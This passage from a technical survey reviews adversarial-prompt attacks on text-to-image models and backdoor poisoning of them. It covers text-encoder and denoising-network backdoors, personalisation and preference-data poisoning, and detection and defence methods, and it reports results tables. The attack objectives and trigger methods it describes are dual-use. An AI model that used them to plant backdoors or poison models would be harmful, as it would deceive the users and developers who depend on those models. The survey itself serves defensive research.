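Zhang, Liu and Wang rely more on the gradient. Their search adds words to a prompt or replaces words other than nouns. It represents each new word by an embedding that can take any value. At every step, it finds the real token with the nearest embedding, runs the text encoder with that token, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the original embedding. The embedding can therefore change smoothly, while the score is always computed for a prompt that somebody could type. *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion* (Du, Liu and Zhou, 2025) also optimizes the text embedding.

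The score itself takes little computation. Zhang, Liu and Wang first have Stable Diffusion draw the target from a plain request, then look for a prompt whose CLIP text embedding points in the same direction as the CLIP embeddings of those pictures. The search runs only the text encoder and generates no new images. The survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues ranks classifying the finished image as the hardest objective to optimise, matching the noise estimates inside the denoising network as the next hardest, and comparing CLIP embeddings as the easiest.

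Zhang, Liu and Wang ran their main test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, combining 100 ordinary prompts with ten target objects, including a pizza, a tractor and a panda. They also ran RIATIG's search under their stricter condition.

| Method | Success when replacing words | Success when adding words |
|---|---|---|
| RIATIG's search | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Gradient search | 44.8% | 35.1% |

The original prompts produced the target in 0.3% of cases. These figures are based on ten images per case, and a case seems to have counted as a success if at least one image showed the target. Across all the images from the gradient search, 25.7% showed the target when the search replaced words and 17.9% when it added them.

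RIATIG's low scores don't contradict its original results, because Liu and colleagues attacked other models and let the whole sentence change, even allowing a misspelling of the target to remain. The comparison shows how much the success rate depends on what the attacker may write. It may also overstate the gradient search's success, because the search optimized CLIP similarity and a version of CLIP was then used to check whether each picture showed the target.

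Banning related words did not keep the target's meaning out of the prompt. The successful additions included a foreign word for the target and the name of a company that makes it. CLIP's text encoder often already represented the whole prompt as a description of the target. Such prompts had an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 21.8% for all prompts with added words. The target also tended to appear early in image generation. Zhang, Liu and Wang could recognise it in the first cross-attention map for 83.6% of the successful prompts with one added word.

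They also tried to change a picture's style, for example to watercolour, while keeping the original object. The search with replaced words succeeded in 29.8% of cases, but the unaltered prompts already counted as successes in 17.5%, so the search added only 12.3 percentage points. Dropping the requirement to preserve the object raised success to 54.5%, but the object was then recognisable in only 68% of pictures, down from 86%.

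Untargeted attacks have much higher success rates. *Gradient-based Automatic Attack of Text-to-Image Model* describes a search that keeps the name of the requested object in the prompt but prevents the model from drawing it. It succeeded with 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. The successful attacks exploited differences in how fast objects take shape during generation, similarities in rough appearance, words with more than one meaning, and the position of words in the prompt. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison with the targeted results, but one would expect the gap because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong object.

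Some attackers use a language model to write the prompts. Language models tend to write fluent sentences, whereas all the other targeted attacks in the survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues produced ungrammatical prompts. *AutoPrompt* shows that a language model can write readable adversarial prompts without access to the image model's internals.

### Swaps that work in only one direction

Average success rates hide large differences between targets. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, studied these differences by swapping one object for another and then trying the reverse. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun, such as a swan or a horse swimming in a lake. For each pair, a search looked for a few tokens that, added to the first sentence, would make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the second. The search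 tried to maximise

$$\cos(\tau(x), \tau(x_{\text{target}})) - \cos(\tau(x), \tau(x_{\text{source}})),$$

where $\tau$ gives the text encoder's output for all the tokens, joined into one long list. The first term draws the prompt towards the target sentence, and the second pushes it away from the original.

CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so five positions can be filled in roughly 3 × 10²³ ways. Shahgir and colleagues used gradients to identify promising tokens, tested combinations of them, and kept the best. Changing several tokens at once succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attacks, and changing one at a time succeeded in 24.4%. They attribute the difference to CLIP's weak representation of how words relate, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

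They ran ten attacks on each pair and generated five images per attack. An attack succeeded if a vision-language model found that most of the images matched the target sentence. Some of the results were very lopsided:

| Scene | Swap | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | Horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| In an aquarium | Fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
| On a mountain | Cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
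| In the sky at sunset | Plane to hot-air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Drawn on a blackboard | Dog to light bulb | 80% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | Human to robot | 60% | 0% |
| Reading in a library | Man to woman | 70% | 50% |

Some swaps, such as a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest, failed in both directions. With only ten attacks per direction, the difference between 70% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between nine successes and none is unlikely to be.

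One of three possible explanations Shahgir and colleagues tested was that more natural sentences are easier targets. For example, a swan in a lake is more ordinary than a horse in a lake. They used a language model to measure how predictable each sentence was and found almost no relationship with success (a correlation of 0.05).

Another possible reason some targets were harder to reach is that the model may have trouble drawing them even when asked plainly. The researchers generated 64 images from each unaltered sentence and counted how many were correct. Targets that the model drew more reliably were somewhat easier to reach, with a correlation of 0.28.

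The best single predictor was the model's own preference for a scene. To find it, they replaced the noun with an empty padding token, as if the prompt were "a ___ swimming in a lake", and took the encoder's output as a baseline. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average when the target sentence was closer to this baseline than the original sentence was, and 12% of the time when it was farther away. In other words, it is easier to push the model towards something it already leans towards. This measure and the reliability of the target work best in combination. Shahgir and colleagues checked the pattern on 1,000 more pairs, which they generated automatically from MS-COCO captions:

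| Target drawn correctly when asked plainly | Sentence closer to the baseline | Success, handwritten pairs | Success, MS-COCO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the time | Target | 60% | 35% |
| At least 90% of the time | Original | 17% | 21% |
| Less often | Target | 17% | 13% |
| Less often | Original | 5% | 9% |

The order is nearly the same in both sets, but the contrast is weaker in the larger one. This may be partly because some of the automatic pairs were hardly different from each other, and the 60% figure comes from only 27 pairs. Preference for a scene correlated with success with a magnitude of about 0.39, so on its own it accounts for only around 15% of the variation. Nobody has explained the preferences themselves. In an aquarium, for example, Stable Diffusion strongly favoured a turtle, though a fish might seem the more likely default.

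The search often put the target's own name into the added tokens, and when Shahgir and colleagues banned the name, it found synonyms or other spellings. A prompt that begins with a horse and ends with the word "swan" names both animals, so the experiment partly measures which of two named objects the model draws when it draws only one. This is informative about the model, but getting a swan from a prompt that doesn't mention one is a different task. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that hidden attacks were not their main concern.

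Colours were very difficult to change, and every attempt to turn a red car blue failed. When the search could use only single keyboard characters, as in the work of Zhuang and colleagues, it could remove an object but not replace it with a chosen one. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that such characters can disturb an embedding without adding information to it. That would explain why a few odd characters can spoil a picture but rarely produce the specific one an attacker wants.

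### Transfer between models

The added tokens from this experiment did not transfer from one model to another. Tokens that worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on version 1.4 and vice versa, and neither set worked on DALL·E 3. Shahgir and colleagues think differences in training data are the main reason. The pattern of easy and hard targets did carry over, though. On version 1.4, the success rate was 55% for pairs that met both favourable conditions and 6% for pairs that met neither. An attacker might therefore learn from one version which objects will be easy to swap on another, but would still have to find new tokens.

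Prompts made of ordinary words seem to transfer better between models. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a search for natural-language prompts whose images mislead an image classifier, which is a different aim from making the generator depart from the prompt. The researchers found 50 prompts on Midjourney and 50 on Stable Diffusion, then tested them on seven models, including DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The effect transferred, probably because it depends on what the words mean, and different models learn similar meanings. RIATIG's prompts, found by searching on the open reimplementation of DALL·E 2, also worked on DALL·E 2 itself, but this was an easy test because the two models share a design.

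*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks and models more systematically. It runs a range of attacks against current text-to-image systems and assesses how often each attack works, how well its prompts transfer, how inconspicuous they are, and whether the resulting pictures are merely wrong or toxic. It is automated, and other researchers can add new attacks, models and measures. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the systems, so the weakness extends beyond the early versions of Stable Diffusion that many earlier studies used.

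The benchmark also produced a collection of prompts that work across a wide range of systems. This proves that transferable prompts exist and that automatic methods can find many of them. It doesn't show how likely a newly found prompt is to transfer, because Glentis and colleagues set out to collect strong prompts. The 60% figure also describes the strongest attacks, not typical ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProTIP* that finding an adversarial prompt shows that a model can fail, but not how robust it is in general. They propose estimating robustness as a probability, with statistical guarantees, instead of looking only for the worst case.

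### Mismatch and harm

The RT2I-Bench collection contains 1,439 prompts that lead to misaligned or targeted pictures and 173 that lead to toxic ones, a ratio of about eight to one. These counts depend on how many attempts the researchers made at each kind and how strictly they selected the results, so they are not success rates and don't show that a mismatch is eight times easier to cause than harm.

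There are still good reasons to expect a gap. A picture can fail to match its prompt in many ways, most of them harmless. A toxic picture has to show something specific, and many systems have safeguards against toxic pictures but not against harmless mismatches. The 2024 survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen studies of attacks on safeguards but only three automatic attacks that aim simply to spoil a picture, so a lack of research interest in harmful pictures probably doesn't explain the gap.

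Frequent mismatches between prompt and image are therefore weak evidence that an attack can produce harmful images. An attack that replaces clocks with buses 60% of the time may never produce a toxic picture.

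## Backdoors hidden inside a text-to-image model

The attacks described so far do not change the model. An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the model first, and the backdoor does nothing until a prompt contains its trigger. A user may include the trigger unknowingly by copying a prompt from a website, using a rewriting tool that inserts it, or typing an ordinary word that happens to be the trigger.

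Most research on backdoors assumes that the victim downloads the model, or a part of it, because training one from scratch is expensive. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) assume in *VillanDiffusion* that a careful user also tests the download before adopting it. The backdoored model must therefore do about as well as a clean one on the usual measures when the trigger is absent, which Chou and colleagues call high utility. It must also reliably produce what the attacker chose when the trigger is present, which they call high specificity.

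An attacker might want a model to draw a bus whenever a prompt contains a trigger, but respond normally to other prompts. Either goal is easy alone, since a model that always draws a bus achieves the first and an unmodified model achieves the second. Achieving both is harder because training that ties the trigger to a bus can also change what the model draws for other prompts.

### In the text encoder

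In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. An attacker using their method needs a copy of the public encoder and a collection of English sentences, but does not need images, the encoder's original training data, or knowledge of the system the victim will build around it.

The training uses two copies of the encoder. One stays fixed as a reference and the other learns, under two penalties:

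- For an ordinary prompt, the penalty grows as the learning copy's embedding moves away from the reference's embedding of the same prompt. This protects normal behaviour.
- For a prompt with the trigger, the penalty grows as the learning copy's embedding moves away from the reference's embedding of the target description. This creates the backdoor.

The training objective is the sum of the two penalties, with a weight on the second. If the target description is "a bus", the learning copy has to give a triggered prompt about a clock the same embedding that the original encoder gives "a bus", while a normal prompt about a clock keeps its old embedding. The image generator needs no changes, because it draws a bus whenever it receives the embedding for one.

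A variant of the method changes only one aspect of the picture, for example by turning it into a black-and-white photo. In most experiments, the trigger was a look-alike character of the kind described earlier.

Struppek and colleagues checked normal behaviour by generating pictures from 10,000 ordinary captions and calculating the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better). They also paired the altered text encoder with CLIP's original image encoder and measured how accurately the pair classified photographs. They checked the backdoor by putting the trigger into 100 captions and using a clean copy of CLIP to compare the resulting pictures with the target description. They then repeated the training without one of the penalties.

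| Text encoder | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original embedding | Ordinary prompts: FID | Photographs classified correctly | Triggered prompts: similarity to target embedding | Triggered pictures: CLIP score with target description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% | 0.22 | 0.303 (target requested plainly) |
| With backdoor | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% | 0.89 | 0.308 |
| Trained without the backdoor penalty | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.1% | 0.26 | 0.157 |
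| Trained without the ordinary-prompt penalty | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% | 0.99 | 0.291 |

The backdoored encoders met both requirements. Ordinary prompts produced pictures almost as good as before, and triggered prompts produced pictures that matched the target description about as well as if the user had asked for it. The triggered pictures scored slightly higher than the plainly requested ones, but this means little because the two averages cover different sets of target descriptions. The first penalty is necessary because without it (last row), the encoder still produced the target when triggered but was useless for anything else, which any user would have noticed.

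Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. A single encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger, and lose only a little classification accuracy. Parts of the original scene sometimes remained after the attack, especially when the trigger was in an extra keyword at the end of the prompt. For some pictures, the attack needed more than one changed character. The variant that changes one aspect of the picture sometimes failed on celebrities, whose appearance the model reproduces very consistently.

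A backdoor in an encoder also affects other systems that use the encoder. When Struppek and colleagues put an altered encoder into an image search engine, queries containing the trigger returned pictures close to the target descriptions. Anyone who uses CLIP to judge the results of an attack therefore needs a copy that the attacker has not altered. Developers can also use the technique protectively by making an encoder treat words for unwanted content as if they were blank, although other wordings may still lead to that content.

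### In the image generator

Chou and colleagues retrained the denoising network and left the text encoder unchanged. They describe the result as the first backdoor of this kind to respond to text. The attacker must control the training of the denoising network and then get somebody to download the retrained network.

The objective again has two parts. Chou and colleagues trained the model on the usual captioned pictures and on a second set of examples in which the caption contains the trigger and the picture is always the same one, such as a particular picture of a cat. The network learns to produce the usual pictures from ordinary captions and the cat from triggered ones. The target is one specific image, whereas Struppek and colleagues aimed at a description that many images could satisfy. So Chou and colleagues measured success by comparing the output with the target image pixel by pixel.

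Chou and colleagues tested ten triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a set of captioned faces and a set of 833 Pokémon pictures. The backdoored model's FID was slightly better than the clean model's on the faces but not on the Pokémon pictures. They suggest this is because the face data was richer and more varied.

The choice of trigger mattered a great deal because the denoising network receives the caption only as an embedding from the encoder. If adding the trigger barely changes that embedding, the network gets nearly the same input with and without it, and the planted picture appears about as often for ordinary captions as for triggered ones. One of the triggers changed the embeddings of the face captions considerably but those of the Pokémon captions only slightly, and its backdoor worked well on faces and badly on Pokémon. Struppek and colleagues avoid this problem by retraining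 the encoder itself, which lets them separate the embeddings of triggered and ordinary captions.

### Through personalisation

Personalisation methods teach a trained model a new concept, such as the user's dog, from a few photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, used these methods to plant backdoors by pairing a name with photographs of something else. For instance, an attacker might pair a phrase that seems to refer to a car with photographs of one particular clock. The attacker has to control this extra training and publish the resulting model, but needs only a few pictures and modest computing power.

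Huang and colleagues compared two popular methods. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the encoder's dictionary and learns an embedding for it, while keeping the image generator frozen. DreamBooth uses tokens already in the dictionary and retrains the denoising network. For each trigger phrase, they generated 100 pictures and used CLIP to classify each as more like the target or more like the object named in the phrase. They also prompted the backdoored models for ordinary objects without the trigger.

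| Test | Clean model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase names a car, target is a clock | – | 100% | 74% |
| Trigger phrase names a fridge, target is a clock | – | 100% | 98% |
| Ordinary request for a clock gives a clock | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Ordinary request for a backpack gives a backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |

The figures for ordinary requests are averages over several backdoored models. Textual Inversion was almost perfect both at handling ordinary requests and at producing the attacker's target when the prompt contained the trigger. DreamBooth often produced the target but did badly on ordinary requests. A user who asked a DreamBooth model for a backpack and usually got something else would soon stop using it.

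Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method stores the new concept. With Textual Inversion, a prompt without the trigger phrase never uses the new embedding, so the planted concept can't affect the image. With DreamBooth, the trigger phrase includes an existing word such as "car". The network already associates that word with cars, which conflicts with learning to associate the phrase with the clock. The exact figures may depend on the training settings, since Huang and colleagues used the defaults of one public implementation. CLIP also only classified the images as one of two kinds of object, so its results can't confirm that a picture shows the particular clock in the photographs.

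When only two of the six training photographs showed the wrong object, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time with either method. An occasional mislabelled photograph is therefore unlikely to create a backdoor by accident.

### How poisoning spreads to related prompts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, looked more closely at how poisoning affects prompts that the attacker did not choose. They retrained Stable Diffusion 2 on a small set of hateful cartoons, each captioned "a photo of a cat". The attacker must control this retraining, as a malicious contractor might. The attack has no hidden trigger, because an ordinary request for a cat sets it off.

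The poisoned models produced images resembling the cartoons when asked for a cat. One of the four cartoons was studied more closely, and requests for a dog, a truck or an airplane also produced images resembling it. Poisoning with that cartoon also did the most damage on everyday captions, raising the FID from 40.4 to 91.9, so a buyer who ran standard tests would probably have rejected the model.

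Wu and colleagues attribute the spread to conceptual similarity, meaning how alike two concepts are to the model, whatever a person might think. To measure it, they had the original, unpoisoned model draw 100 pictures for each of two prompts, $p$ and $q$. They then calculated

$$S(p,q) = \frac{1}{|I_p|\,|I_q|}\sum_{i \in I_p}\sum_{j \in I_q}\cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where $I_p$ and $I_q$ are the two sets of pictures and $e_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, taken from BLIP, a model that, like CLIP, relates images to text. With 100 pictures per prompt, this is the average of 10,000 cosine similarities. Trucks were the least similar to cats, but even they scored about 0.60. The spread weakened as similarity fell, both when the poisoning aimed at cats and when it aimed at dogs.

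A ranking of four concepts is weak evidence. All the prompts began with "a photo of a", so some of the spread may come from the shared words. It is also hard to say whether 0.60 is high without knowing what two unrelated pictures would score.

Another experiment supports the explanation better. Wu and colleagues added one correctly labelled picture of a dog to the poisoned training set. Requests for dogs produced dogs again, requests for trucks and airplanes recovered too, and the FID in the worst case fell to 49.4. Adding correctly labelled pictures of cartoon cars, which are less similar to cats, did not fix requests for dogs, even with ten pictures. If the spread were just general damage from retraining on bad data, the choice of correct pictures should matter less.

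The same idea fits the earlier results. Chou and colleagues' backdoor also affected ordinary captions when the trigger hardly changed the embedding, and DreamBooth's trigger phrases contained names of everyday objects. In each case the attacker changed how the generator responds to an embedding, which also affected prompts with similar embeddings.

### In the preference data

Developers often give a model a last round of training based on human preferences. People choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, and the model learns to produce pictures like those they chose. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 models released since mid-2023 in *The Alignment Illusion*. None had explicitly reported this kind of training before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 included it.

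The BadReward attack puts misleading comparisons into the preference data. In the simpler version, the attacker supplies the pictures and labels which one is preferred. For prompts that mention fruit, for example, the preferred picture always contains strawberries and the other never does. The attacker needs no access to the image model.

The more demanding version assumes that independent annotators give the verdicts and the attacker only submits pictures. The attacker slightly alters a good picture of other fruit so that it looks normal to people, but an image encoder gives it an embedding close to that of a strawberry picture. The annotators choose it because it looks better than a deliberately poor alternative, and the training then rewards whatever the encoder detected. The attacker needs to know which encoder the developer uses and have a copy of it, which is realistic when the encoder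 is a public model such as CLIP. They also need access to the annotation process, which Duan and colleagues assumed but did not test.

In a blind test, three annotators chose the altered picture in 92% of 120 comparisons and flagged fewer than 1% of the altered pictures as abnormal. The competing pictures were worse by design, which makes the 92% less impressive.

Duan and colleagues tested the version with independent verdicts on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using two common ways of training on preferences. In one, the image model learns directly from the comparisons. In the other, a separate reward model first learns to predict the verdicts, then scores new pictures during the image model's training. Three vision-language models voted on whether each finished picture contained the target.

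| Target | Image model | Before the attack | Direct training | Training with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries when the prompt mentions fruit | Stable Diffusion XL | 9% | 79% | 86% |
| Strawberries when the prompt mentions fruit | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| Anime style when the prompt mentions a cat | Stable Diffusion XL | 4% | 83% | 53% |
| Anime style when the prompt mentions a cat | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0% | 16% | 2% |

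The attack also raised the rate substantially for the four other targets, on both models and with both kinds of training, so it failed only for the anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Duan and colleagues think this model rarely or never draws cats in a flat anime style. A reward model can only reward pictures that the image model produces, so there was nothing to reinforce. But a low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because another target initially appeared in less than 2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, and the attack raised that to at least 68%.

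The backdoor hardly affected performance on ordinary prompts. On 1,920 of them, the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) went from 28.65 to 28.84 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 29.05 to 28.92 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The FID improved slightly, but Duan and colleagues attribute this to their choice of reference images. These came from the Flux family of models, which had also made many of the pictures in the preference data.

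Unlike the others, this backdoor reduces the variety of the model's pictures without causing a mistake that a user could point to in any one of them. A strawberry is a fruit, so a picture of strawberries is a correct answer to a request for fruit, and the attacker's influence is visible only across many pictures.

Preference training can also weaken backdoors from earlier stages. When Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 before the preference stage and then trained it on clean preferences, the backdoor gradually faded. However, the prompts in that clean training contained the trigger word. A developer who doesn't know the trigger might not include it often enough to get the same benefit.

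### In models with several text encoders

Struppek and colleagues attacked a model with one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has three: a smaller and a larger version of CLIP, and T5. If an attacker alters only one, the generator still receives accurate encodings of the user's prompt from the other two. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such a model an attacker has to alter.

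Researchers applied the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* to each of the model's three text encoders separately, then tested all seven combinations with at least one altered encoder. They assumed an attacker who could access the encoders but not the rest of the system. They tried four kinds of target, from replacing the whole picture to changing only an action, such as making a person touch an animal instead of pointing at it.

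Next, they tried to make the change itself smaller by freezing the chosen encoders instead of fully retraining them. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of additional numbers that adjust a network's calculations. Chou and colleagues had used the same kind of adapter on the image generator.

| What the backdoor changes | Smallest set of encoders that works as well as all three | Success with full retraining of that set | Success with adapters | Size of adapters relative to all three encoders |
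|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All three | 98% | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | Larger CLIP | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Style | Both CLIPs | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | Both CLIPs | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

The attacker had to alter every encoder to replace the whole picture reliably. Altering only the two CLIPs reduced success to 70%, presumably because T5 still passed on the original request. T5 contains about 85% of the encoders' 5.6 billion parameters, so full retraining for this target takes a lot of compute. Adapters avoid most of that computation because they have only about 11 million parameters. Extra encoders therefore make some backdoors harder to plant, but they give little protection against one that only swaps a dog for a cat.

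Actions were the hardest target, and altering T5 as well did not help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of people and animals depends partly on the image generator, which they did not alter. A vision-language model judged actions and whole pictures by answering a yes-or-no question about each picture, while trained classifiers judged objects and styles, so small differences in success rates between rows mean little.

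The adapters seem to have left the model's normal behaviour intact. The FID was 24.5 for the clean model and between 24.3 and 25.0 for the models with adapters. Chen and colleagues also report that CLIP scores on ordinary prompts stayed close to the clean model's 15.0 (again multiplied by 100). That is strangely low for pictures that match their prompts, since pictures in *Rickrolling the Artist* scored 15.7 against an unrelated target description. The two studies may have calculated the score differently, but the FID is the safer evidence here.

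A smaller comparison suggests that some older backdoors work poorly on newer models. Chen and colleagues tried to replace one object in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in Stable Diffusion XL, which has two text encoders. The personalisation attack of Huang and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6% on Stable Diffusion XL, while the attack on the text encoders succeeded at least 98% of the time on both. Each figure comes from a single target object. The number of retrained parameters also suggests that the personalisation attack was the DreamBooth version, which was already the weaker one.

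Several newer systems, such as Qwen-Image, again use a single encoder, which is now a large language model. They have no clean second encoder to pass on the original prompt, so an attacker might again be able to replace the whole picture by changing only one component. None of these studies tested such a system.

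## How backdoors and prompt attacks differ for a defender

An adversarial prompt and a backdoor can lead to the same wrong picture, but they leave the defender with different things to fix.

| | Adversarial prompt | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Sending prompts; some searches also need the model's internals | Changing the training data, a component or the finished model |
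| Time of the attack | When someone uses the model | Before the user gets the model |
| What the attacker alters | The prompt | The model |
| Who types the prompt | Usually the attacker | Often an ordinary user |
| Can the user be the victim? | Only by copying the prompt from someone | Yes, without knowing it |
| Does the effect carry to other models? | Sometimes | To systems that reuse the altered part |
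| What removes it | Rejecting or rewriting the prompt | Replacing or repairing the altered part |

A defender who blocks an adversarial prompt still has a sound model, although the attacker can search for another prompt. A backdoor stays in the model even after its trigger is blocked, and there may be others, since a single text encoder can hold dozens. The backdoor also carries over when the altered component is reused in another model. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put a backdoored text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision, a model with extensive further training. Their detector recognised triggered prompts on all three.

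### A clock in place of a bus

Suppose a prompt that reads like a request for a bus produces a clock. In a prompt attack, the model is unaltered, and the attacker has found an odd wording that steers it towards a clock. Anyone who sends the same text to the same version of the model will probably get a clock too. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has altered the model, perhaps by training the text encoder to treat a character that looks like an ordinary letter as a request for a clock. A user who pastes a caption containing that character gets a clock, while someone who types the same sentence on an ordinary keyboard gets a bus.

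Removing the odd part of the prompt brings back the bus whether the cause is a backdoor or a prompt attack, so that test can't tell them apart. The defender can distinguish them by running the same prompts, with the same starting noise, on the suspect model and a clean copy. The defender repeats this with several different starting noises because one picture is weak evidence.

| Prompt | Suspect model | Clean copy | Likely cause |
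|---|---|---|---|
| The odd prompt | Clock | Clock | Adversarial prompt |
| The odd prompt | Clock | Bus | Backdoor |
| A plain request for a bus | Clock | Bus | Poisoning that affects ordinary prompts |
| A plain request for a bus | Clock | Clock | An ordinary error of the model |

The clean copy has to come from the original developer and be the same version as the suspect model. Adversarial strings often fail on other versions, so if the wrong version produces an image of a bus, a suspect model with no backdoor could appear to have one. The same mistake is possible if the suspect model has had legitimate extra training and the attacker tuned the prompt to that model.

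The defender can also try the odd word or character in unrelated prompts. If it is a trigger that the attacker trained on many captions, the clock should also appear when the prompt asks for a dog or a beach. A string that someone found by searching for a way to change one prompt will often do nothing in others. Another test is to swap the clean text encoder into the suspect system. If the clock disappears, the backdoor was in the encoder. Users of a closed service can't do this because they have neither a clean copy nor access to the parts.

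### Borderline cases

Some poisoned models have no secret trigger. In the experiment by Wu, Yu and colleagues described earlier, an ordinary request for a cat produced the planted cartoon. The poisoning method Nightshade, which Chen and Zhu (2026) reproduced in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, also attaches the wrong pictures to an everyday word. As with a backdoor, the attacker acts in advance and the user is the victim. But the defender has no suspicious character to strip from the prompt, and the user can't avoid the affected word without giving up the request. Anyone who asks for the affected thing will notice the problem, though.

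The BadReward attack is harder to classify, because no single strawberry picture is a mistake. The defender would have to generate many pictures with each copy of the model and compare how often strawberries appear.

Look-alike characters can be mistaken for a planted backdoor trigger. For example, a Greek letter in the prompt can turn a city in the image into a Greek one, but it has this effect on an unmodified model too. The defender can therefore solve the problem by cleaning up the prompt.

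### Defences against prompt attacks

Many adversarial prompts contain misspelt words, so an obvious defence is to correct the spelling before the model processes the text. Liu and colleagues tested this by running RIATIG's prompts through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, which found no errors in 20% of them. One of these was a well-formed sentence about a fruit stand, which passed because Grammarly checks spelling and grammar, not what image the prompt will produce.

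Spelling repair would not necessarily stop the other 80%. RIATIG's search was free to use typing errors, and an attacker who expected a checker could search for correct sentences instead. Liu and colleagues also recorded only whether the checker flagged an error, not what the model drew from the corrected text. If the misspelt word is a scrambled "clock", correcting it would produce a prompt for a clock. The picture might not change, but a person or program reading the corrected prompt could recognise what it was for.

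Repair also damages some honest users' prompts. A program that corrects every unknown word will alter names and deliberate misspellings in lettering. Converting look-alike characters to Latin ones is safer in an English prompt, but would damage a prompt written in Greek or Russian.

Several systems check the meaning of the prompt instead. The survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues describes Latent Guard, which learns an embedding space where prompts for banned content lie close to the banned concepts, and rejects prompts that are too close. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn an ungrammatical adversarial prompt into a natural sentence, then applies a word list and a classifier to that sentence. A check on the finished image can catch what the prompt check misses, although a few violating images got past both in the OpenAI test described at the start. Liu and colleagues note that building an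 image filter requires many examples, and that some harmful images, such as deepfakes, are hard to define. None of these checks would flag a harmless image, such as a clock.

The remaining approach is to make the model less sensitive by training it on adversarial examples. *Robustness in Both Domains* applies this to CLIP's text encoder alone. The encoder receives captions with small character changes and learns to give each one an embedding close to that of the unaltered caption. The rest of the generator can stay as it is, because the embeddings it receives for clean captions hardly change. As described earlier, this improved results on altered prompts, and the loss on clean inputs was minimal. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues had used much the same approach against look-alike characters.

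Such training teaches the encoder to ignore small character changes. It gives no obvious protection against a fluent, correctly spelled sentence that happens to produce a clock. Retraining the whole generator on adversarial prompts might help more, but Liu and colleagues point out that this would take a lot of work for a model like Imagen, whose training set has about 460 million image-text pairs.

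Defenders have also put much more effort into harmful content than into robustness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that research had largely overlooked small errors in prompts, although users often make typing errors. They list 17 methods for removing an unwanted concept from a model, only three of which account for adversarial prompts. These three search for prompts that bring the concept back, edit the model again, and repeat.

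### Finding a trigger by its effect on attention

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. In *T2IShield* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a trace that any trigger might leave in cross-attention, the mechanism through which words influence parts of the picture. For each token, the model produces a map of the parts of the picture that draw on it. In a normal prompt for a bus under a tree, the map for "bus" differs from the map for "tree". When a trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, the maps for all the tokens start to look alike, an effect Wang and colleagues call assimilation.

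Their simpler detector measures how much the maps differ:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|M^{(i)} - \bar{M}\|,$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$ averaged over the denoising steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the average of all the maps. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. A low $F$ means that the maps are similar, and the detector flags the prompt. A second detector examines how the maps vary together and learns the boundary from examples of ordinary and triggered prompts.

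Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 3,000 ordinary prompts and 3,000 prompts with triggers that were new to the detectors. The F1 score in the table combines the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Detector | F1, backdoor in the text encoder | F1, backdoor in the image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between maps | 95.0% | 78.0% |
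| How maps vary together | 90.8% | 86.9% |

False alarms are the main weakness. Against the backdoor in the image generator, the simpler detector caught 95.8% of triggered prompts, but only 66.1% of its alarms were correct. If half of the prompts in that test were ordinary, as in the test set overall, it flagged about half of the ordinary ones. Both detectors add less than 0.3% to the time needed to generate a picture.

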